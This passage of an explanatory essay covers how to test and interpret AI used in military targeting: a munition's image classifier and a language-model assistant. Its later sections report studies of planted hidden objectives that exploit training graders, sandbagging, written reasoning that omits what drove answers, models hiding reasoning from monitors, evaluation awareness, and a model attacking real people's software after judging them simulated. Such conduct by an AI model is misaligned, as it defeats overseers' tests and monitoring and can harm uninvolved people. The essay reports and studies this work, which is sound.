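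Radar provides a milder example. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, trained a network on radar images of military vehicles taken from 17 degrees above the horizontal. It identified 99 per cent of vehicles viewed from 15 degrees and 96 per cent of a smaller set of types viewed from 30 degrees. Both experiments are old, and current networks may lose less accuracy. But accuracy fell by three percentage points when the angle nearly doubled and by 26 in one region after a few years, and it would have been hard to guess which change would matter more. Maven reportedly lost even more accuracy with tanks in snow.

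Tests from one war may also be a poor guide to another, as Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out. The organisation wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have safeguards, and argues that tests and simulations can give only a partial picture of how a system fails. That is true, but the staff can make the picture more complete. If the brigade has a few days, it can fly an unarmed drone over the supply route, have analysts label the lorries in the film, and run the film through a copy of the munition's network. The commander would learn more about that road from several flights at the planned hour than from thousands of pictures taken in another country.

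The bounds apply only if the lorries in the attack come from the same source as those in the test, but an enemy trying to deceive the network can show the camera whatever the network handles worst. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent in ordinary traffic therefore doesn't limit the errors an enemy can cause. The American manual requires tests against tampering with training data and against inputs designed to mislead a model. These tests can find weaknesses for engineers to repair. If the testers find none after a month, the commander learns that deceiving the network would take that team more than a month, which is useful to know but can't be expressed as an error rate.

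### Flagging unfamiliar pictures

If testers can't cover every condition, the munition might be able to detect conditions they didn't cover. The network's own score is unreliable for this, because networks often give high scores to pictures unlike any they were trained on. Engineers can add a separate detector, which might compare the pattern of activity inside the network with those that training pictures produced. If the difference is too large, the munition does not dive.

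Engineers set the detector's threshold on familiar pictures, for instance so that it flags 5 per cent of them. They can then expect it to flag about 5 per cent of further familiar pictures, which will make the munition miss some targets. Nobody can guarantee what share of unfamiliar pictures it will catch, because "unfamiliar" covers everything the engineers have not seen. Testers can leave all the winter pictures out of training and measure how many the detector flags, but a result for snow is weak evidence about smoke. A farmer's truck with a canvas roof may look familiar, so the detector may not flag it. The detector is still worth having, because a munition that holds back in some strange conditions is safer than one that never does.

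A method called conformal prediction can guarantee a maximum probability of false alarms. Suppose engineers take 999 civilian lorries that were not in the network's training data and rank them by the score that it gives each for "military truck". They set the munition's threshold at the 990th score from the bottom, so that nine lorries score higher. If the next civilian lorry comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Only ten of those places are above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 10/1,000, or 1 per cent. The guarantee holds even if the network is bad, but the threshold will then be so high that the munition misses most military trucks.

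The guarantee depends on the words "from the same source", which strictly mean that the order in which the lorries arrive must make no difference to the probabilities. This condition is called exchangeability, and it fails when snow or enemy action changes the pictures. Statisticians have extended the method to some kinds of change, but engineers then need to know how much more common each sort of picture has become, and they rarely will for a road behind enemy lines.

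Even when the condition holds, the 1 per cent is an average over all civilian lorries and over the possible choices of the 999, so the rate for dairy lorries could be 10 per cent if the rate for the others is low enough. Engineers can calibrate a separate threshold for each type of lorry, provided they have enough pictures of each and the munition can identify the type. The guarantee also does not set the share of matches that are military, which still depends on the traffic.

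### What testers can tell the commander

Testing contributes to all six questions from the section on the law, though for some of them it supplies only part of the answer.

| Question | What testers can provide | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What will it treat as a target, and how often will it be wrong? | Error rates with upper bounds, by type of vehicle | Very rare mistakes, and mistakes an enemy provokes |
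| 2. In which conditions does that hold? | Separate results for each condition tested | Every condition nobody tested |
| 3. Where, for how long and how many times may it strike? | Whether the munition stays in its rectangle and stops after forty minutes | Faults that appear only in combat, such as an untried form of jamming |
| 4. What civilian harm should the commander expect? | The false-alarm rate | The number of civilians on the road, which the commander needs for an estimate |
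| 5. How will a failure show itself, and can anyone stop it? | How often operators notice a wrong dive and call it off in time | How the same operators perform when tired and under fire |
| 6. Which warning signs oblige the commander to act? | Changes that raised the error rate in tests | Signs that nobody has yet connected with errors |

Testing gives weaker answers about the assistant. Testers can give it old files in which a newer report contradicts an older one and count how often it overlooks the newer report. But each file takes an analyst hours to prepare, and a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

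For the munition, the second question is the most troublesome. Suppose every test picture was taken in summer, and the first snow falls the night before the attack. The testers have no figure for performance in snow, and there may be no time to film the road. A commander who still wants to attack would need to know which features of an army truck the network relies on, and whether snow covers them.

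## Finding out what a target-recognition model responds to

An analyst who has a copy of the munition's network can look for those features before the snow falls. Heat maps mark the pixels that influence a score. Alteration tests change part of an image and measure the effect on the score. Concept-based models reach their answer through features that people have already named. Sparse autoencoders split a network's internal activity into features, which people then try to name. Each method can produce a convincing but false account of what the network does, so the analyst has to know which claims a result supports.

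### Heat maps and the horse photographs

The simplest heat map uses the same calculus as training, but keeps the weights fixed. A program computes ∂*S*/∂*x*, the rate at which the score *S* for "military truck" would change if a pixel *x* became slightly brighter. It repeats this for every pixel and colours the large values red. The map shows that small changes to the red pixels would affect the score, but it does not establish the effect of a large change, such as removing a canvas roof.

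Other heat maps differ in where they measure influence. Grad-CAM combines the activity in a late layer of the network with its gradients, then enlarges the coarse result to cover the image. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of detecting animals in aerial photographs, favors variants that keep each position separate, because averaging over the whole image loses small objects. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the units of the layer below and repeats this down to the pixels, whose values add up to the score.

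*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used relevance propagation to map which parts of an image two classifiers relied on. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.) Both classifiers did very well on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For pictures of horses, the deep neural network's map marked the horse and rider. The map of the other, an older kind of classifier, marked the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a previously unnoticed tag naming their source. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a Ferrari, that classifier labelled the car a horse.

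The deep network also relied on a false cue. People missed it when they looked through the network's maps for all 20 categories, but a program that grouped the maps by similarity found it. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the border that engineers had added to make the pictures square, which was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes. The munition's training pictures could contain a similar cue. If one type of drone filmed most of the army trucks, the munition's network might have learned to recognise trucks by the text that this drone prints on its footage.

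### Maps that hardly depend on the network

A heat map can look sensible even when the network has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps at each step. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. But maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, stayed nearly the same. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and needs no training. The values in integrated gradients maps changed a great deal, but a bird was still visible, so an analyst judging by eye could have been fooled.

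*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of this test depends on the pictures used. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop also passed. An analyst should therefore repeat the test on the munition's own network and pictures instead of relying on a published list of good methods.

Later evidence is worse for heat maps, because it concerns trained networks and a cue much like the horse tag. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, which made it a useful cue. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. The networks trained under the first condition used the watermark. Their chance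 of rating a random dog picture as more likely to show a dog than a random cat picture fell from 92 to 79 per cent once the watermark was equally common on both.

All five heat-map methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present, whether the network had learned from a useful watermark or a useless one. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in importance, while its usefulness in training explained 2 to 3 per cent. Several methods also gave the watermark less importance when the researchers changed only how brightness was encoded, so that dark pixels had high values.

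The conclusion about the horse tag still holds because the researchers also cut the tag out and pasted it elsewhere. The map alone would have been weak evidence. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a heat map attributes a whaling ship's suspiciously high score for a military class to its harpoon. That explanation is plausible, but an analyst should edit out the harpoon gun and run the picture again before accepting it. Newer methods need a similar check. *H-Sets* (2026) correctly marked a decoy patch planted in pictures of handwritten digits, but the patch is conspicuous, so the method should also be tested on a network that ignores the patch, where it should leave the patch unmarked.

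### Taking the vehicle out of the picture

An alteration test supports a stronger claim than a heat map does. If the analyst changes only the roof and the score drops, the score depended on the roof or on something that changed with it. The test also requires less access, since anyone who can submit pictures and read the scores can run it without the model's weights.

It is better to fill the gap with part of another real photograph than with a black rectangle, which may lower the score simply because it is unlike anything in the training pictures. The analyst should also make an equally large change to a part of the picture that shouldn't matter, to see how much the editing alone moves the score.

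Radar researchers have used such tests for two decades on MSTAR, the public collection of images of ten types of military vehicle on which Chen, Wang and colleagues trained their network. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) includes several results. When one group removed the ground around the vehicles, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as far as when they removed the vehicle. When another group replaced the ground with different ground, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60 per cent.

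Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much the ground contributed. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, and replaced all three with noise. Restoring the regions one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, shows how much each region adds on average to the score for the correct vehicle. This average is the region's Shapley value, a game-theory formula for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. Across eight networks, the ground's share was between 27 and 50 per cent, and in four of them it was larger than the vehicle's.

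The ground could be this useful because the contrast between vehicle and ground varied by vehicle type in the same way in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues evened out the contrast, the ground contributed less, but the larger networks still used its texture.

Shaya asked whether newer data had solved the problem. ATRNet-STAR, a much larger collection, shows 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and on that square alone.

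| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The network trained only on backgrounds had nothing else to learn from, so its 63 per cent shows that the collection contains a shortcut, but not how much a network trained on whole images relies on it. The last column is better evidence of that. In new scenes, networks did eight percentage points better without most of the background, so the background must have been causing errors in the networks that were given it. Even the square includes a good deal of ground, since it is 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle is about 45.

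Training on more radar images did not help. Shaya repeated the experiment with SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored the same as the other network on whole MSTAR images and six points higher when the vehicle was blanked out.

This matters to a commander because part of the munition's test score may come from the network recognising the test range's background rather than the target. The munition would lose that part of its accuracy on a different road, and it could mistake a farmer's lorry for a target on a track that looks like those at the range.

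Some false cues are not confined to one part of the picture, so an analyst cannot cut them out. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network was trained on images of 30 types of vehicle from two heights and ten types from only one. Shaya then tested it on those ten types from the other height, where the viewing angle differed by 45 degrees. It identified 9 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 22 per cent when the training set had no images of any type from that height, and it misidentified nearly 90 per cent as one of the 30 types it had been trained on from both heights. The look of the viewing angle had apparently become a cue. If the munition's developer had photographed army trucks from steeply above and civilian ones from the side, the network might classify a lorry seen from steeply above as military, whatever the ground beneath it.

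### Cues that nobody suspects

The analyst can test the roof, the ground and the viewing angle because someone thought of them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied whether explanations of a network's output can reveal cues that nobody has thought of. They planted false cues in the training pictures, for example a hospital's tag on hand X-rays of young children, and confirmed that the networks relied on them. Heat maps marked the tag when a picture contained it, but they also tended to mark it for networks that did not use it. They were unreliable for a blurred background even when the researchers knew about the blur. None of the three kinds of explanation the researchers tried conclusively revealed a cue that the user did not already suspect.

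*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a different way of scoring explanations and concluded that some may detect unknown cues after all. However explanations are scored, though, a heat map cannot mark something absent from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to recognise sheep by a red patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of such a mistake did not reveal the reason. The researchers found it by tracing which training pictures had most influenced the answer, since those did contain the patch. If a munition fails to recognise an army truck on asphalt, the cause could likewise be the lack of a dirt track.

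It helps to look for patterns across thousands of pictures, as the program that found the aeroplane borders did. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds statistical tests. It ranks the blocks of a picture by importance and compares the rankings of different networks over a whole collection. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tried another approach at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works on defence. A model trained on images and text sorted test pictures by their surroundings, and a second model described each group in a few words. An analyst could then see whether errors were concentrated in one group, such as "snow, trees". The method found disturbances that the researchers had added to photographs of dogs. It also grouped pictures of military vehicles by surroundings, but the descriptions overlapped, and the researchers do not think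 it can replace human inspection yet.

### Models that work through named features

A developer can avoid some of this analysis by building the munition's network as a concept bottleneck model. The first part of such a model scores features that people have named and labelled, such as "canvas roof", "six wheels" or "mounted gun". The second part uses only those scores to classify the object, for example as a "military truck". An analyst can read the scores, set "canvas roof" to zero and see whether the classification changes.

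This supports the claim that the answer depends on the number labelled "canvas roof", but it doesn't show that the number measures canvas roofs. Training rewards a model for getting the final answer right, so the number may come to carry other useful information, perhaps about brown ground. Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measured leakage on photographs of celebrities and found 41 and 42 per cent in two models but 92 per cent in another. The model with 92 per cent had been the only one to avoid serious leakage on a collection of simple shapes, so a good result on one collection is a poor reason to trust such a model on another.

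A model may also infer one feature from the others instead of detecting it directly. For example, it might give a farmer's lorry with military wheels and an open bed a high score for "canvas roof" because military wheels and canvas roofs appeared together in training. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) examines this failure in pictures that combine features in new ways, and finds that the misread features can still satisfy the rules meant to catch errors. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) offers a partial remedy by basing each score on a single image patch of known size. The analyst can then check whether that patch contains a roof.

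The brigade bought a finished munition with an ordinary network, so these models are an option for its successor. An analyst can still test whether an existing network responds to a named concept, such as canvas roofs. The analyst collects pictures with and without canvas roofs, finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two sets, and measures how the score changes along that direction. Adebayo and colleagues found this more reliable than heat maps for visible cues, provided the analyst knew which concept to test.

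### Splitting the network's activity into features

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of concepts. Suppose one layer of the munition's network describes each part of a picture with 768 numbers. Single numbers rarely mean anything, because the network stores more features than it has numbers and spreads each feature over many of them. The autoencoder is a small second network that turns the 768 numbers into a much longer list, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds the original from it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, write the two steps as

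**z** = σ(*W*ₑᵀ(**x** − **b**)) and **x̂** = *W*_dᵀ**z** + **b**,

where **x** is the layer's activity, **z** the long list of features and **x̂** the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights *W*ₑ and *W*_d and the offset **b** to make **x̂** close to **x** while keeping most of **z** at or near zero. The function σ helps by setting small or negative values to zero.

The analyst looks at the pictures in which each feature is strongest and names the feature after what they share, for instance "ruts" if they all show wheel ruts. The analyst then suppresses the feature to check that the score for "military truck" falls.

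Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with a network that identifies aircraft, which is close to the munition's task. Several features matched recognisable parts of an aircraft, and Sharma checked some of them by suppressing them and by blurring the corresponding image patches. Other features mixed unrelated things or gave only a rough location. Switching features off can also improve a network's accuracy. In one set of tests in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), accuracy on the group of pictures the network handled worst rose from 78 to 84 per cent, but that was the best of dozens of combinations, and some of the others made the results worse.

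*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found meaningful features in several kinds of model, but work from 2026 has been more sceptical about the methods for recognising them. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 autoencoders that reproduced 89 to 99 per cent of the variation in a network's activity. A language model then described each feature from captions of a few pictures and predicted where it would be active in others. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity never exceeded 0.43. Poor captions may account for part of this, but the usual measures of quality also disagreed with one another.

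Klotz and colleagues used pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. A feature for stripes should switch on in the second picture. Of the measures they compared, only their own reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about sparse autoencoders in general. Autoencoders with partly random features scored about as well as fully trained ones, both for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for editing a network's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). An analyst who reports a "ruts" feature should therefore show that a random feature of similar strength does not have the same effect.

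### What an analyst could tell the brigade

Suppose the brigade's analyst starts with heat maps of 200 trucks. Many of the maps are red along the roof edges and on the ground beside the wheels. Both areas are full of sharp lines, so they might show up red whatever the model relies on, but the analyst can test whether it uses them. Using an autoencoder, the analyst finds a feature that is strong on wheel ruts, and switching it off lowers the model's score for army trucks on dirt tracks.

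The analyst then cuts 400 army trucks and 400 civilian lorries out of their photographs and pastes each one onto a dirt track and onto asphalt. To check whether pasting itself affects the scores, the analyst also pastes each vehicle onto another stretch of its original surface, and the scores hardly change. The results in this invented case are as follows.

| | On a dirt track | On asphalt |
|---|---|---|
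| Army trucks recognised | 94% | 54% |
| Civilian lorries taken for army trucks | 12% | 2% |

These figures are consistent with the test report. If nine tenths of the army trucks in the test stood on dirt and nine tenths of the civilian lorries on asphalt, they average out to the 90 per cent recognition and 3 per cent false alarms that the brigade has been using. Testers could have found the problem by sorting their results by road surface, but they had not recorded the surface because they did not think it mattered.

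If the supply route is unpaved, 200 civilian lorries will produce about 24 false matches instead of six. If four army trucks are also on the road, about 14 per cent of the matches will be military, rather than the 38 per cent the commander would have calculated from the report.

Pasted pictures lack real shadows and dust, so the finding also needs a test with real lorries. The brigade can park ten civilian lorries on a dirt track, fly the munition's camera over them, then move the same lorries to asphalt and repeat the flight. Ten lorries are too few to measure a 12 per cent error rate, but the analyst can compare each lorry's score on the two surfaces. A consistent rise on dirt would show up even if no lorry passed the threshold of 0.9.

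The analyst can only predict how the munition will behave in the coming snow. Snow hides the track, so the munition should miss more army trucks without attacking more lorries. The opposite could also happen, because traffic soon cuts dark ruts into fresh snow and the network may treat them like ruts in mud. The first drone film after the snowfall would help to settle this.

The commander needs one sentence from this work: "On unpaved roads, the munition mistakes about one civilian lorry in eight for an army truck, and nobody has tested it on snow." The commander could then move the rectangle to a paved stretch of the route, but the munition would miss nearly half of the army trucks there.

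## Examining language models used in targeting

The brigade's analyst could learn a good deal about the munition's network by moving trucks between dirt tracks and asphalt, because the picture was the network's only input. The assistant that proposes the rectangle uses patrol reports, intercepted messages and notes on drone footage. An analyst can also change these one detail at a time, but there are far more details to change. The assistant also gives a paragraph of reasons with its answer, and these may mislead the analyst about the real cause.

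### Open files, hidden instructions and plausible reasons

A staff with forty reports on file can choose ten of them in about 850 million ways, before anyone changes their order or wording. Testers of the munition could divide their pictures by season, light and type of lorry, but nobody has a comparable list of how files of intelligence reports differ. Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same file can produce two different rectangles, and testers have to run each file several times.

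The staff may not see everything the model receives. The company that builds an assistant usually puts standing instructions, called a system prompt, before whatever the user submits. A line such as "prefer the most detailed source" might explain why the assistant relied on a detailed three-week-old patrol report rather than a one-line note about a market. The company can change that line without changing the model's weights, so a digital fingerprint of the weights would not reveal the change. An enemy who knows that the staff feed intercepted messages to a model can also write messages intended for the model.

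The paragraph of reasons may make up for less of this than it seems to. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic, add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had presumably learned that explanation from texts that teach addition, and the method it used from practice at predicting answers. An assistant trained on staff papers could likewise learn to write the reasons officers give without using those reasons itself.

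### Probes and steering

An engineer who has the weights can look for the cause in the numbers the model computes. At each word, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, here called **h**. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read one fact from this list:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*)).

The engineer records **h** for many texts where the fact is true and many where it is false, then adjusts the weights **w** and the offset *b* until *p* is near 1 for the true cases and near 0 for the false ones.

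For the assistant, the fact might be that a newer report contradicts the one saying the road is empty. The engineer prepares 1,000 pairs of files that differ only in the dates of two reports, records **h** just before the model begins its answer, and trains the probe on 800 pairs. If the probe sorts the remaining 200 pairs correctly, the model's activity contains the information that the older report is out of date, but the model may not use that information.

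Steering tests whether the model uses it. The engineer subtracts the average activity for current reports from the average for outdated ones, which gives a direction **v**, and adds a multiple of it while the model is working:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**.

If the rectangle moves when α is large but does not move when the engineer adds a random direction of the same size, the model's choice depends on something along **v**. If the probe fails, the assistant probably did not identify which report was newer, and a standard date format might help. If the probe succeeds but steering has no effect, the model has the information but does not seem to use it, so better formatting is unlikely to be enough.

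### Disappointment with sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only what someone has trained it to detect. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into a long list of features as they do for image networks, would reveal things nobody had thought to look for. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested the method on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those they had used to build the detector. Detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than ordinary probes, which also needed little computation.

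One likely reason is that an autoencoder divides up the model's activity without regard to the task its features will later be used for. If it spreads harmful intent over several features, or loses part of it in the reconstruction, a detector built on those features cannot recover what is missing. The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of this experiment and partly because attempts to use the features for other purposes, such as making a model forget something, had also failed.

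Other researchers got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders at finding false cues and poor training data, uses for which the autoencoders had at first looked promising. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random autoencoders scored almost as well as trained ones. They also built artificial data in which they knew every true feature, and the autoencoders recovered 9 per cent of those features.

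These results are a reason not to rely on a list of features as an inventory of what the assistant responds to, but they are a weaker objection to using the list for test ideas. If a feature labelled "market day" appears in a few files, an engineer can build a proper test around it even if the list omits a hundred others.

### From Dallas to Austin

Features are more informative when researchers can see how one leads to another. Lindsey and colleagues traced these links with attribution graphs, which show the steps between a prompt and the model's answer. They first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons in part of the original. For a given prompt, a program then calculates how strongly each active feature affects later features and the answer, and discards the weak connections. The researchers name the remaining features and group those with related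 meanings.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the sentence, or worked out the state and then its capital. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time.

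The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues had to check it against the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features in Claude itself, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital. They also suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

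The last test is the most convincing because the model gave the specific wrong answer that had been predicted. If an engineer could similarly replace "road empty" with "road busy" partway through the assistant's processing, and the rectangle then moved to another road, the commander would have good evidence that the assistant takes traffic into account.

The researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a graph for today's file may not explain how the model processes tomorrow's. The Dallas sentence is nine words long, while a brigade's file may run to thousands.

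The replacement model also cannot explain why the assistant drew on the three-week-old report instead of the newer one, which is what the brigade most needs to know. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine which earlier words influence the one they are processing. The replacement model copies the attention pattern from the original without explaining how it was formed, so it can show only what the assistant did with the old report after drawing on it.

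### Searching for planted objectives

To test whether such tools help an auditor, researchers have hidden something in a model and asked others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the automatic graders that score answers during training. Documents in its training data described these flaws, for instance that graders give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The model then put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong.

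Researchers planted a hidden objective in a language model and gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it, without telling them what had been planted. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as an ordinary customer does, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke the unwanted behaviour. The experiment cannot establish which kind of access made the difference, because it involved only four teams and always supplied weights and data together.

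A larger study casts doubt on whether the weights are the main reason. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) produced 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights Meta publishes. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to a particular country. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the models not to admit it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right.

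| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many text openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that has the target predict what a user would write next | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the start of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Results of a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
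| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the target's internal activity, although two of them require more control over the text than many suppliers allow. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit with any kind of model. Some of the other internal methods helped when the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it and had used the weaker form of training against admitting it. For those models, internal tools had an average success rate of 47 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for conversation alone. Internal tools made almost no difference for models that had learned from examples of the behaviour.

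The agent was part of the problem. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool that produced good evidence in a separate test could still fail to improve the investigation, because the agent seldom used it, could not distinguish the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and a stronger one might use the same tools better. The scoring was also generous. An officer auditing the brigade's assistant would not know which of ten guesses was right and would have to investigate them all.

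A model that deliberately performs below its ability is even harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to do this under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones, partly because those models imitated a weaker model well. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had underperformed without disclosing this in its output.

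### What written reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out their working before they answer. This text can omit things that influenced the answer, though it seems a more promising guide than an explanation written afterwards. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases, and that of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, in 39 per cent.

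In another experiment, the same researchers trained a model on tasks with a flaw that let it earn a high score for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six kinds of task it mentioned doing so in its written reasoning in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Rewarding a targeting assistant whenever analysts accept a proposal would be worryingly similar to this training.

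A ministry can repeat the first experiment without access to the model's weights. Its testers could add a remark to several hundred old files saying that the divisional commander prefers the eastern road. They would then measure how often the paragraph of reasons mentions the remark in cases where the rectangle moves east. That share could be very different for another influence, such as the order of the reports.

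Defenders of written reasoning can reply that hints are easy to use. A model doesn't need to write anything down to copy a professor's answer, but it may need to write a great deal to plan an attack from forty reports, and it can't leave out steps that it has to write down to reach the answer. This argument holds for steps a model has to write down, but models can now do more without writing. The British government's AI Security Institute tests models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening. According to a summary of the measurements by the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems that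 would take six minutes.

AISI also instructed models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, though doing so over tens of thousands of words remained difficult. These results measure what models can omit when told to, whereas the 2025 figures of 25 and 39 per cent measured what models mentioned without that instruction. The results do not show that omissions have become more common in ordinary use, but they weaken the assumption that the text must contain some trace of how a model reached a difficult conclusion.

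### Models that suspect a test

Testing is the obvious alternative to trusting the assistant's reasons, but its results may not carry over if the model recognises a test. In AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. (An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

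Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43 per cent, but it measures something narrower. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools went through transcripts of the company's automated tests. In 43 per cent of them, readings from inside the model connected an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The share for three earlier models was between 32 and 36 per cent. cheema objects that the system card, the report Anthropic publishes with a new model, gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed those choices, whether for better or worse.

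The missing estimate can determine how much evidence a test provides. If the ministry tries the assistant on 500 old intelligence files and it makes no serious mistake, the usual calculation puts the upper bound on its error rate at about 0.6 per cent, assuming that suspicion of a test has no effect on its behaviour. But if the assistant is more careful whenever it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96 per cent of the files, only the other 20 files are good evidence about ordinary work, and the upper bound rises to 13.9 per cent. The assistant might suspect tests much less often than Mythos did in tests designed to tempt it, but the ministry would have to measure how often it does.

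An engineer with access to the model's weights can also estimate the effect by steering. The engineer finds the direction in the model's activity associated with treating its input as a likely test, suppresses it and runs the 500 files again. A rise in mistakes would suggest that the first run understated the error rate, provided that suppressing a random direction does not cause the same rise. This is probably the strongest argument for examining the assistant's internals.

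Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded, through faulty reasoning, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

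An assistant could make the same mistake with a war. Its training text probably contains far more war games and fiction than real operations orders, so it might take a real file for an exercise. Asking it whether the lorries are real would not be enough of a check, because Mythos 5 could answer that kind of question correctly and still act against its answer.

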